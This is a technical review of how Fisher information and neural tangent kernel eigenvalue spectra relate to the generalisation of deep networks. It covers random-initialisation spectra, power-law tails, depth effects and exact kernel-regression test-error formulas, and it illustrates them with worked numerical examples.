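# Fisher and neural tangent kernel eigenvalue spectra and the generalisation of deep networks

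## The two matrices, their shared eigenvalues and what generalisation means

The Fisher information matrix and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are both matrices built from a neural network's gradients, the rates at which its outputs change as its parameters change. The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, while the NTK has a row and a column for every training example. In the simplest setting, the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions, called eigenvectors, and the full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Many studies since 2018 have tried to infer from this spectrum how well a network will generalise, meaning how well it will perform on data outside its training set.

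Eigenvalue spectra are of interest because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a deep network generalises. Classical statistics expects a model with too many parameters to fit the noise in its training data and so predict badly. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, yet still predict well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews this pattern, which is usually called benign overfitting. Counting the directions in parameter space that change the predictions, weighted by how much they change them, looks more promising, and the eigenvalues provide such a count.

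### One Jacobian, two matrices

Take a network with P parameters, collected in a vector θ, and a single output f(x; θ) for each input x. For N training examples, the Jacobian J is the N-by-P matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output with respect to θ on each example. The N-by-N matrix JJᵀ is the NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients on two examples, so JJᵀ is a Gram matrix. When an entry is large, a gradient step that changes the prediction on one example tends to change the prediction on the other too (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Some authors use "NTK" only for the infinite-width limit and call the matrix of an actual network, at its current parameters, the empirical NTK.

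The Fisher information matrix, F, comes from statistics. Suppose the network's output defines a probability distribution over possible labels. If the parameters shift by a small vector dθ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ dθᵀF dθ. For squared loss, which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on the output, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) show in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* that F is the average, over inputs, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Averaging over the N training examples gives F = JᵀJ/N. A small parameter change along an eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue changes the predictions a lot. If the eigenvalue is zero, the training predictions stay the same to first order.

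Suppose there are two examples and three parameters, and J has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The entries of the NTK, JJᵀ, are the inner products of these rows, so the NTK has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0 and are about 2.618 and 0.382. JᵀJ has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its eigenvalues are about 2.618, 0.382 and 0. The extra zero corresponds to the third parameter, which affects neither output. The Fisher matrix is JᵀJ divided by N = 2, so its eigenvalues are about 1.309, 0.191 and 0.

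To prove that the two matrices always share their nonzero eigenvalues, suppose u is an eigenvector of JJᵀ, so that JJᵀu = λu, with λ ≠ 0. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu). The vector Jᵀu cannot be zero, because then JJᵀu would be zero too, so it is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. Swapping J and Jᵀ proves the converse. In the example, multiplying the NTK eigenvector (1, 1.618) by Jᵀ gives (2.618, 1.618, 0), which is an eigenvector of JᵀJ.

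This equality holds for any matrix J, whether or not it comes from a neural network. A network with a million parameters, one output and a thousand training examples has at most a thousand non-zero Fisher eigenvalues and at least 999,000 zeros. The non-zero ones can be found from a thousand-by-thousand matrix instead of a million-by-million one. Karakida and colleagues use the same method in their proofs, deriving the statistics of the Fisher matrix from what they call its dual, which is the NTK divided by N. With C outputs, J has CN rows, one for each output on each example, and the equality still holds under squared loss.

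### Where the equality needs care

A classifier usually passes its C outputs through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. Karakida and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix then loses its simple form and becomes JᵀQJ/N, where Q is a weighting matrix. For an example on which the network gives the classes probabilities g₁, g₂ and so on, the block of Q has gₖ(1 − gₖ) on its diagonal and −gₖgₗ elsewhere. With two classes, the block's non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5, but about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, so confident examples add almost nothing to the Fisher matrix. Karakida and colleagues also trained a wide network on artificial two-class data, and found that the largest eigenvalue of the unweighted matrix stayed constant while that of the softmax Fisher matrix shrank towards zero. A falling Fisher eigenvalue in a classifier may therefore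 reflect rising confidence, with no change in the gradients.

The name "empirical Fisher" is used for two different matrices. In much machine-learning work it means a matrix built from the observed labels, which Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) examine in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Statisticians, and Karakida and colleagues, instead use "empirical" for the ordinary Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs. The ordinary Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's own predicted distribution, and Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already warned that it differs from the label-based matrix in important ways. For squared loss, the label-based matrix multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual (the prediction minus the label). If the residuals in the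 worked example were 1 and 0, the second example would contribute nothing. Once a network fits all its data, the whole label-based matrix is zero, whereas JᵀJ/N generally is not. Kunstner and colleagues worry that studies of network properties which used the label-based matrix as a stand-in for curvature may have reached wrong conclusions. Drawing one label per example from the model's own distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation.

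A third matrix, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue and its trace are common measures of sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters. For the loss ½‖f − y‖², where f is the vector of predictions and y the vector of labels, the Hessian is JᵀJ plus the sum over examples of each residual times the second derivative of that example's output. This second term, the residual curvature, disappears when the network fits the data exactly, and the Hessian is guaranteed to equal the Fisher matrix (up to the factor N) only in that case. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) keeps this term in its analysis because its regularised networks do not fit the data exactly.

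The scale of the eigenvalues also depends on how the network is parameterised. Jacot and colleagues define the network so that each layer's weights are divided by the square root of the preceding layer's width, whereas the usual practice is to apply that factor to the random initial weights. Both conventions represent the same functions but give different gradients and therefore different spectra, so eigenvalues from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

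### The finite matrix and the kernel behind it

Each entry of the NTK matrix is a value of the kernel Θ(x, x′), a function defined for any pair of inputs, not only training examples. Given a distribution over inputs, the kernel has its own spectrum, possibly infinite, with eigenfunctions in place of eigenvectors. Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, relate these eigenfunctions to the Fisher matrix's eigenvectors for networks that train only their output layer. An eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, used as output weights, defines a function whose mean square over the inputs equals the eigenvalue. After rescaling, these functions are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Takeuchi and colleagues also note that the training-set version is the special case in which the input distribution weights each training point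 equally, and that it converges to the population version as the data grow.

With few data, the sample and population Fisher matrices can differ a lot. Suppose a model that is linear in its parameters has four equally likely gradients, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The population Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 0.75, 0.75 and 0. A sample containing only the first two gradients gives the matrix from the worked example, with eigenvalues 1.309, 0.191 and 0. Its nonzero eigenvalues differ by a factor of about seven, although the population's are equal. This matters because performance on new data depends on the population, but in practice the matrix can only be computed from a sample.

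### How the eigenvalues set the speed of learning

Consider gradient descent with very small steps on the loss ½‖f − y‖², and write r = f − y for the vector of residuals. The parameters move at the rate −Jᵀr. The outputs move at J times that rate, and the labels stay put, so

dr/dt = −JJᵀr.

This equation holds for a network of any width, but it is easy to solve only if JJᵀ stays constant as the parameters change. In that case, one can write r as a sum of eigenvectors of the NTK with coefficients cᵢ. Each coefficient then obeys its own equation, dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, with solution cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0)e^(−λᵢt). Each eigenvector's share of the error therefore decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

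In the worked example, after one unit of time, the component with eigenvalue 2.618 has fallen to 7% of its starting size and the component with eigenvalue 0.382 only to 68%. The effect on the total error depends on the labels. A starting residual of (1, 1) lies almost entirely along the fast eigenvector, and 3% of its squared length remains after one unit of time. For a starting residual of (1, −1), which lies almost entirely along the slow eigenvector, 44% remains. The Jacobian and the eigenvalues are the same in both cases. The cases differ in target alignment, which is how much of the function to be learned lies along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

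Real data give far more uneven spectra. For 512 images of handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 (after division by N), so error along the first component decays about 42 times as fast as error along the second. The first component is nearly a constant function, so this gap mainly reflects the network learning the average output quickly and everything else slowly. They also used the exponential decay to argue for stopping training early, on the ground that directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. This early argument linking the spectrum to generalisation depends on an assumption about the labels that the spectrum alone cannot justify.

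Under the same gradient flow, the output at any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate −Σ Θ(x, xₙ)rₙ, summed over the training examples. A kernel that stays fixed during training therefore determines the test predictions as well as the training ones. In that case, if the kernel matrix is also invertible, the trained network's output is the kernel ridge regression solution in the limit of zero ridge, plus a contribution from the network's random initial function. Kernel ridge regression fits a function with a fixed kernel by minimising squared loss plus a penalty, the ridge, on the function's size.

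In the lazy regime, the parameters move so little during training that the NTK stays fixed. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling, the kernel of a fully connected network becomes deterministic at random initialisation as the width goes to infinity, and then stays constant during training. Zhao sets out the usual mechanism for wide but finite networks. When the kernel is well conditioned, the error falls fast, so the parameters have little time to move and the kernel stays well conditioned. In Jacot and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the kernel of a network of width 10,000 stayed almost unchanged over 200 steps, while that of a network of width 500 visibly grew.

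Few people think this regime describes deep learning in practice. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that nothing that happens inside the network during training in this regime affects how its outputs evolve, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Lavie and colleagues likewise note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, in the feature-learning regime, where the kernel adapts to the task during training.

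### Effective dimension

In kernel ridge regression, the fitted values on the training set recover a fraction λ/(λ + ridge) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension, which measures how many directions the regularised model uses. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) gives the general rule that each eigenvalue far above the ridge adds about 1 to this sum and each one far below it adds about 0. For example, with eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 and a ridge of 1, the fractions are 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09, so the effective dimension is 1.5. Lowering the ridge to 0.01 raises it to 2.9.

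*Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) uses the same sum, but variants are common. Some results square each fraction before adding, which in the example gives 1.08 instead of 1.5. Kharel and colleagues use a squared version with the Jacobian of the trained network and the full Hessian, including residual curvature. In *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models*, Pastori, Eyring and Schwabe (2025) use the same name for a different quantity, a measure of capacity computed from the Fisher matrix. They found that its effect also depends on alignment with the target. A high value tends to help a model with no bias towards the function it has to learn, while a low value tends to help a model already biased towards it.

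### Test error and the generalisation gap

Test error is the error on unseen data, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 10 points, but it predicts better than one with 9% training error and 12% test error, whose gap is only 3 points. A bound on the gap therefore limits the test error only when the training error is also known. Studies also differ in what they count as unseen data. Kharel and colleagues measure the gap with fresh noisy labels at the training inputs, which is an easier test than new inputs.

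A small experiment by Lavie and colleagues shows why eigenvalues might influence test error. They fitted polynomials to noisy samples of known functions and rescaled the polynomial terms, which changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenfunctions. The rescaling made no difference when there were fewer terms than samples. When there were more, many polynomials fit the data perfectly and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest coefficients, so the rescaling changed the test error, though a wide range of scalings did about equally well.

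### The claim in three steps

Karakida and colleagues ended their 2019 paper with the link to generalisation still open. They had calculated eigenvalue statistics for wide networks with random weights, and they pointed to three studies that connected such eigenvalues to generalisation: Suzuki's error bound of 2018, Sun and Nielsen's complexity measure of 2019, and Yang and Salman's spectral analysis of the same year. They expected their own results to lead to a better understanding of learning, without offering a theorem that went from the eigenvalues to test error. The claim that the spectrum explains generalisation needs three steps:

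Step 1: For a given architecture, set of weights and distribution of inputs, one can compute the spectrum.

Step 2: For a fixed kernel, the spectrum, together with the target's alignment and the noise in the labels, determines the test error.

Step 3: A trained network of practical size predicts as some such fixed kernel would.

Establishing one step does not establish the next. An exact formula for the eigenvalues at random initialisation belongs to Step 1 and does not involve the target. Step 2 is a statement about kernel regression, and it could be entirely true even if no useful network behaved like a kernel machine. Step 3 is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the kernel at initialisation or the kernel after training. The claim about the initial kernel is testable before training starts, but feature learning could make it false. The claim about the trained kernel is compatible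 with feature learning, but that kernel depends on the training labels, and a formula derived for a kernel chosen independently of the labels does not automatically apply to it.

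## Eigenvalues calculated for networks with random weights

The spectrum is easiest to compute before training begins, while the weights are still random. In a wide layer, sums over units then have almost the same value for every random draw of the weights, so the eigenvalues can be calculated by hand.

### A matrix with two values

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, did this calculation for fully connected networks of any depth using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces sums over many random units with their expected values. The weights are Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/M, where M is the width, and each input is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. They worked with the dual matrix (the NTK divided by N).

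The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the activity of the unit that feeds the weight times the backpropagated signal at the unit that receives it. Within one layer, the inner product of the gradients on two examples is therefore the overlap between their activities times the overlap between their backward signals. As the width grows, each overlap converges to a value that depends only on whether the two examples are the same or different. Other differences between pairs are negligible because independent Gaussian inputs in many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal.

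Simple recursions calculate these overlaps in each layer from those in the layer before. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If they have no biases and a weight variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming units, the overlap of an example's activities with themselves stays at 1 in every layer. The overlap between two different examples starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so any two patterns of activity overlap.

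Summing the layers' contributions gives a dual matrix whose diagonal entries are all ακ₁M/N and whose off-diagonal entries are all ακ₂M/N. The constant α depends on the relative widths of the layers, and κ₁ and κ₂ come from the recursions.

Without the common factor, an example of such a matrix with N = 100 has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Multiplying it by a vector of ones gives 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 in every position, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 50.5. If a vector's entries sum to zero, the off-diagonal terms subtract half of each entry, which leaves 0.5 times the vector. There are 99 independent vectors of this kind, so the other 99 eigenvalues are all 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue makes up just over half of the total of 100.

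That direction raises or lowers all the predictions together. It resembles the nearly constant leading component that Jacot and colleagues found for handwritten digits.

### How the outliers scale, and how to remove them

Under the usual parameterisation, the largest Fisher eigenvalue grows in proportion to the width M, while the average over all P eigenvalues shrinks like 1/M. The average is low partly because some eigenvalues are zero whenever P exceeds the number of examples N. But Karakida and colleagues also proved that, for any N, the number of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold grows at most in proportion to M, whereas P grows like M².

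A network with C outputs has C outliers. Different outputs share no weights in the last layer, so to leading order the dual matrix splits into C blocks of the same two-value form. In *Pathological spectra*, Karakida and colleagues give the corresponding Fisher eigenvectors as combinations of the average gradients of the C outputs. When N grows in proportion to M, the next eigenvalue is at most of order √M. In their test on tanh networks with ten outputs and a width of 200, the histogram of eigenvalues had two separate clusters, and deleting the ten largest eigenvalues of each network removed the upper one.

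The original proof treats the weights in the forward pass as independent of those in the backward pass, although they are the same weights. Greg Yang later proved that the recursions hold without this assumption for a wide class of activation functions. The formulas closely matched the eigenvalues that Karakida and colleagues measured in random tanh, ReLU and linear networks with Gaussian inputs. The outlier of order M disappears in a tanh network without biases, because positive and negative activities cancel and the overlap between different examples stays at zero.

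The growth with width also depends on the parameterisation. Under Jacot and colleagues' parameterisation, neither the average nor the largest eigenvalue of the NTK depends on M, and the largest grows with the number of examples, N, instead. In the worked example, raising N from 100 to 1,000 increases the largest eigenvalue from 50.5 to 500.5 and leaves the rest at 0.5. Both parameterisations represent the same functions, so the size of the largest eigenvalue alone cannot show how well those functions generalise.

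For classifiers with a softmax output, Karakida and colleagues found the same dependence on width, again with C eigenvalues of order M. These outliers no longer coincide, however, because the softmax weighting matrix has a range of eigenvalues that spreads them apart and gives the spectrum a tail. Karakida and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments by other researchers, who found as many outliers as classes.

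Subtracting each output's average over the inputs removes the outliers, with or without softmax. In the worked example, this changes the eigenvalue of 50.5 to 0 and leaves the other 99 at 0.5. When Karakida and colleagues applied the subtraction to wide ReLU networks with N equal to M, the whole NTK spectrum stayed within a fixed range as the width grew. The outliers vanish when the outputs shift by a constant, which suggests that they carry little information about the task. Normalisation layers that include such a subtraction have a similar effect.

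The largest Fisher eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Near a minimum with zero training error, gradient descent without momentum cannot converge if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this eigenvalue. Karakida and colleagues trained networks of many widths at many learning rates, on artificial data and on handwritten digits, and the boundary between convergence and divergence lay close to the calculated one. This agreement supports the calculation as an account of optimisation, but they did not measure test error in these experiments.

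### The bulk of the spectrum

The 99 equal eigenvalues in the example are an approximation, because each entry of a real network's matrix differs slightly from its limiting value. These differences shrink as the width grows, but there are N² of them, and if N grows in proportion to M, together they spread out the bulk of the eigenvalues. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, describes this spread.

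The basic result here is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the distribution of eigenvalues of a random Gram matrix. This matrix contains the inner products of the columns of an M-by-N matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with variance 1/M. If M were infinite, every eigenvalue would be 1. With twice as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.91, even though the columns are only noise. An uneven bulk of eigenvalues is therefore not necessarily evidence of structure in the data.

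Pennington and Worah used random matrix theory to derive the limiting spectra of the Fisher matrix and the conjugate kernel for networks with one hidden layer. The conjugate kernel is the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer's activations, and it equals the NTK when only the output weights are trained. For activation functions whose average slope is zero under Gaussian input, the limiting spectrum of the conjugate kernel is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

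Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the theory to deep networks whose widths grow in proportion to N. They start with the spectrum of the inputs' Gram matrix. At each layer, they shrink this spectrum towards 1 by an amount that depends on the activation function's average slope, then add the noise caused by the layer's finite width. In the limit, the NTK has the same spectrum as a weighted sum of the Gram matrices of all the layers, including the input, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity term keeps the eigenvalues away from zero. If the average slope is zero, each layer shrinks the spectrum all the way to 1, and the limit does not depend on the input spectrum.

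Fan and Wang assume that activations average zero and that the network has no biases, which rules out the outlier that Karakida and colleagues found in their mean-field calculation. They also assume that the training examples are nearly orthogonal to one another, which is weaker than assuming Gaussian inputs.

Natural images violate even this weaker condition. Fan and Wang found that the calculated and measured spectra agreed closely for 3,000 Gaussian inputs and five hidden layers of width 6,000. For 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the calculated NTK spectrum matched the measured one only after they removed the ten directions in which the images varied most. Those directions carry the broad patterns that many photographs share.

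Expanding the kernel as a power series gives results that depend less on the inputs. For inputs of length 1, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, write the infinite-width kernel as c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + c₂(x·x′)² and so on, with no negative coefficients. The constant term c₀ adds the same amount to every entry of the matrix, so the largest eigenvalue is at least a fraction c₀/(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …) of the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this fraction is about 44% whatever the directions of the inputs, which shows that the single large outlier is not an artefact of Gaussian data.

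The rest of the spectrum depends on the data. Murray and colleagues proved that, once the constant term is removed, the NTK can be spread over many directions only if the inputs are. They compared Caltech101 photographs with Gaussian inputs in random networks of width 500. Both produced a dominant outlier. The remaining eigenvalues fell steeply for the photographs, whose own spectrum is very uneven, and much more gradually for the Gaussian inputs. Calculations that assume Gaussian inputs therefore miss much of the structure that a network trained on photographs could use.

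### The power-law tail

For a fixed input dimension d, how fast the eigenvalues of the kernel itself fall depends on how smooth the kernel is. The ReLU function's kink at zero gives the NTK a term proportional to the distance between its inputs x and x′ when they are close, so the NTK has a kink at x = x′. In *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, Velikanov and Yarotsky used this to show that the n-th NTK eigenvalue of a ReLU network with one hidden layer falls like n^−(1 + 1/d) for a wide range of smooth data distributions.

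The 1,000th eigenvalue is smaller than the 100th by a factor of 100 when d is 1, about 32 when d is 2, and about 13 when d is 10. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the factor would be barely more than 10.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, proved the same exponent for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Earlier proofs for deep networks had required inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Li and colleagues map ordinary inputs onto part of a sphere and prove that restricting the kernel to that part doesn't change the rate of decay, as long as the density of the inputs falls off fast enough at large distances. The exponent is the same for every fixed depth and all these distributions, so the reason a deep network generalises better than a shallow one, or one data set is easier than another, has to lie in the constants, the earlier eigenvalues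 or the target.

The activation function changes the tail of the spectrum. For networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Murray and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall faster than any power law when the activation is tanh or a Gaussian function. Both functions are smooth everywhere, unlike ReLU, which has a kink.

It is doubtful that a practical data set can reveal much of this tail. In Velikanov and Yarotsky's numerical tests with d between 1 and 10, the power law began at a later rank as d increased. Yang and Salman (2019) calculated in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that, for high-dimensional inputs without special structure, the kernel has large groups of equal eigenvalues, with about dᵏ/k! in the k-th group after the constant. With 576 input values, close to the number of pixels in a handwritten-digit image, the fifth group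 has about 520 billion members, while the image collection ImageNet has about 15 million examples. A power law measured on real images may therefore come more from the images' own spectrum than from the kink in ReLU, which matters for theories that derive test error from the exponent.

### Depth and the complexity of the target

None of the calculations described so far uses the labels, so randomly shuffling a data set's labels would leave all these spectra unchanged. Predicting generalisation from the initial spectrum therefore also requires information about the target.

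Yang and Salman chose targets whose exact position in the spectrum they knew. Their inputs are strings of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. On such inputs, the NTK's eigenfunctions are the products of subsets of the d numbers, such as x₁ or x₂x₅x₇. The eigenvalue depends only on the product's degree, which is how many numbers it contains. The degree also serves as a measure of complexity.

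Yang and Salman's measure, fractional variance, is the share of the eigenvalues' total that belongs to a given degree. Suppose that d = 3 and the eigenvalues for degrees 0 to 3 are 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Each eigenvalue is counted once for every product of its degree, and there are 1, 3, 3 and 1 such products. The total is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1, and degree 1 has a fractional variance of 30%. Yang and Salman conjectured that a kernel learns targets of a given degree better when that degree's fractional variance is larger.

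They computed the shares for d = 128 and networks with 1 to 128 hidden layers. For each degree, the share was largest at a particular depth and fell beyond it. That depth increased with the degree (for the sigmoid-shaped "erf" activation, this holds among odd and even degrees separately). So on this measure, deeper networks suit more complex targets, but each target has a best depth.

To test the conjecture, Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks of various depths on polynomials of known degree. Validation loss tended to be lowest where the fractional variance was high, and the best depth increased with the degree. They also found a best depth for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where the degree of the target is unknown. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a spectrum computed before training can help predict performance after it.

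Yang and Salman call fractional variance "clearly just a rough indicator". Its relation to loss changed with the target's degree, and with whether all the layers were trained or only the last. At higher degrees, losses were high at every depth, so the comparison of depths covers only fairly simple targets. In erf networks, fractional variance sometimes predicted that training only the last layer would work better than training all the layers, but in the experiments it never did. Using the measure also requires knowing the target's degree, which is usually unknown for real data.

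In the same paper, Yang and Salman question a more general explanation of generalisation, that random networks already favour simple functions. They drew 10,000 random ReLU networks with seven binary inputs and rounded their outputs to +1 or −1. A single function made up more than 10% of the sample. With erf units and a large weight variance, no function appeared twice. The conjugate kernel's spectrum explains the difference, since in the ReLU case the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the eigenvalue total. Whether random networks favour simple functions thus depends on the activation function, the weight variance and the depth.

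### Very deep networks

If the NTK had exactly the two-value form, the network could not generalise. In the lazy regime, leaving aside the initial function, the prediction for a new input is the row of kernel values between that input and the training examples, multiplied by the inverse of the training kernel matrix and then by the labels. In the example with N = 100, every kernel value between a new input and a training example would be 0.5, so every prediction would be 0.5/50.5 times the sum of the labels, or 0.99 times their average. The network would fit any training labels perfectly but make the same prediction for every new input. Everything it could learn about the differences between inputs depends on the small variations among the kernel entries, which the leading-order calculation drops.

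Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied these variations in very deep networks. As depth increases, the NTK approaches the two-value form whatever the inputs are. The limit depends on whether a layer shrinks or enlarges small differences between inputs, and this depends on the variances of the weights and biases. They call the network ordered if the differences shrink, chaotic if they grow, and critical at the boundary. They measure how easily a network trains by the NTK's condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by a typical one from the bulk. A high value means that some parts of the error decay very slowly.

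| Type of network | Condition number as depth grows | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Grows exponentially | Continue to depend on the input |
| Critical | Approaches (N + 2)/2 | Shrink towards zero like 1/depth |
| Chaotic | Approaches 1 | Shrink towards zero exponentially |

In the ordered case, all the entries of the matrix become nearly equal. With N = 100, a diagonal of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.999, the eigenvalues are 99.9 and 0.001, and the condition number is about 100,000. In the chaotic case, the diagonal entries become much larger than the off-diagonal ones. If the off-diagonal entries are instead 0.001, the eigenvalues are about 1.1 and 1.0, so training is fast in every direction. But the kernel value between a new input and a training example is an off-diagonal entry, so it becomes negligible beside the diagonal and the prediction goes to zero. In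 the ordered case, the variations that distinguish one input from another also become tiny, but the small bulk eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, so inverting the training matrix magnifies the variations again and the predictions still depend on the input.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic region, every network reached 100% training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. In the ordered region, training accuracy fell as the networks became deeper, but generalisation improved. The boundaries of trainability and generalisation followed the depths predicted by the theory.

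A well-conditioned NTK therefore does not guarantee low test error, and in these networks the best-conditioned kernels generalised worst. However, the theory describes the limit of large width and depth, and a network of moderate depth can keep enough variation in its kernel to both train and generalise. Xiao and colleagues also note that narrow layers or a high learning rate can take a practical network out of the lazy regime, so their theory no longer directly applies.

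## Exact test-error formulas for fixed kernels

For kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel, a short formula gives the average test error from the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients on the eigenfunctions, the number of training examples N, the ridge and the amount of label noise. Unlike any of the spectra calculated for random networks, the formula depends explicitly on the target. It gives the size of the error, including constants, rather than only a bound, so an experiment can contradict it. The formula belongs to Step 2 of the claim and leaves open whether a trained network predicts as a kernel machine would.

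### How to compute the error

The formula uses the eigenvalues of the kernel under the full distribution of inputs, not those of the training matrix. A mode is an eigenfunction φᵢ together with its eigenvalue λᵢ. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal and have a mean square of 1, and the target is the sum of vᵢφᵢ over all modes. The label noise has variance σ², and the regression adds a ridge δ to the diagonal of the N-by-N kernel matrix. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, do the calculation in four steps.

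First, find the positive number κ that solves

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = N.

The sum is the effective dimension from the first section, with κ in place of the ridge, so κ acts as an effective ridge. If there are more modes than examples, κ is positive even when δ is zero. κ shrinks as N grows.

Next, compute each mode's learnability,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

This is the fraction of the coefficient vᵢ that the regression recovers, averaged over training sets. It is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above κ and close to 0 for eigenvalues far below it.

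Then compute the overfitting factor,

E₀ = N/(N − Σ Lᵢ²).

Finally, add up the errors:

test error = E₀ × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²].

The test labels are also noisy in this convention, so a perfect predictor would have a test error of σ². Target power in a mode with zero learnability has the same effect as noise. Other papers scale κ and the ridge differently, but the formula is the same.

### One spectrum, two test errors

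Suppose that N = 5, there is no ridge or noise, and the kernel has four eigenvalues of 9 and fourteen of 1/9. Then κ = 1 solves the first equation, because the top modes have a learnability of 0.9 and the bottom modes 0.1, and 4 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.1 = 5. The squared learnabilities sum to 3.38, so the overfitting factor is 5/(5 − 3.38), or about 3.09.

If the target is a single top mode with a coefficient of 1, the test error is 3.09 × 0.1² ≈ 0.03. If it is a single bottom mode with the same coefficient, the test error is 3.09 × 0.9² ≈ 2.5. The eigenvalues, N and the training error (zero) are the same in both cases. Predicting zero everywhere would give a test error of 1, so the regression does worse on the second target than it would with no data. It has to fit the five labels exactly, and it does so mostly with the top modes, which are not part of the target.

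Simon and colleagues show that, without a ridge, the first training examples increase a mode's test error if its eigenvalue is less than the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by twice the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, this threshold is about 4.3, well above 1/9.

A ridge of 4.5 raises κ to 3, which lowers the learnabilities to 0.75 and 0.036 and the overfitting factor to 1.83. The test error rises from 0.03 to 0.11 for the top mode and falls from 2.5 to 1.7 for the bottom one. If the top-mode target's labels have noise of variance 0.1, the ridge lowers the test error from 0.34 to 0.30. The best ridge therefore depends on the target and the noise as well as the spectrum.

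With only five examples, these numbers are approximations. Multiplying N, the ridge and the number of eigenvalues of each size by the same factor, such as 1,000, does not change them. As that factor goes to infinity, the formula becomes exact if the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables.

### The conservation law and the derivation

In the example, the learnabilities add up to N. Simon and colleagues define the learnability of a function with mean square 1 as its inner product with the prediction obtained by training on its values. They proved that, for any kernel and any training set, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions sum to exactly N, provided there is no ridge and the kernel matrix is invertible. With a ridge, the total is smaller.

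The proof relies on the regression being linear in the labels, which means that a matrix T turns the target's coefficients into the learned ones. The learnability of mode i is the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ, so the total learnability is the trace of T. This equals the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, where K is the training kernel matrix. Each eigenvalue μ of K contributes μ/(μ + δ) to the total, or 1 when δ is zero.

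The modes share a fixed total learnability, and raising one eigenvalue can only increase that mode's learnability and reduce the others'. No kernel is good for every target, because a target with mean square 1 and learnability L has a test error of at least (1 − L)².

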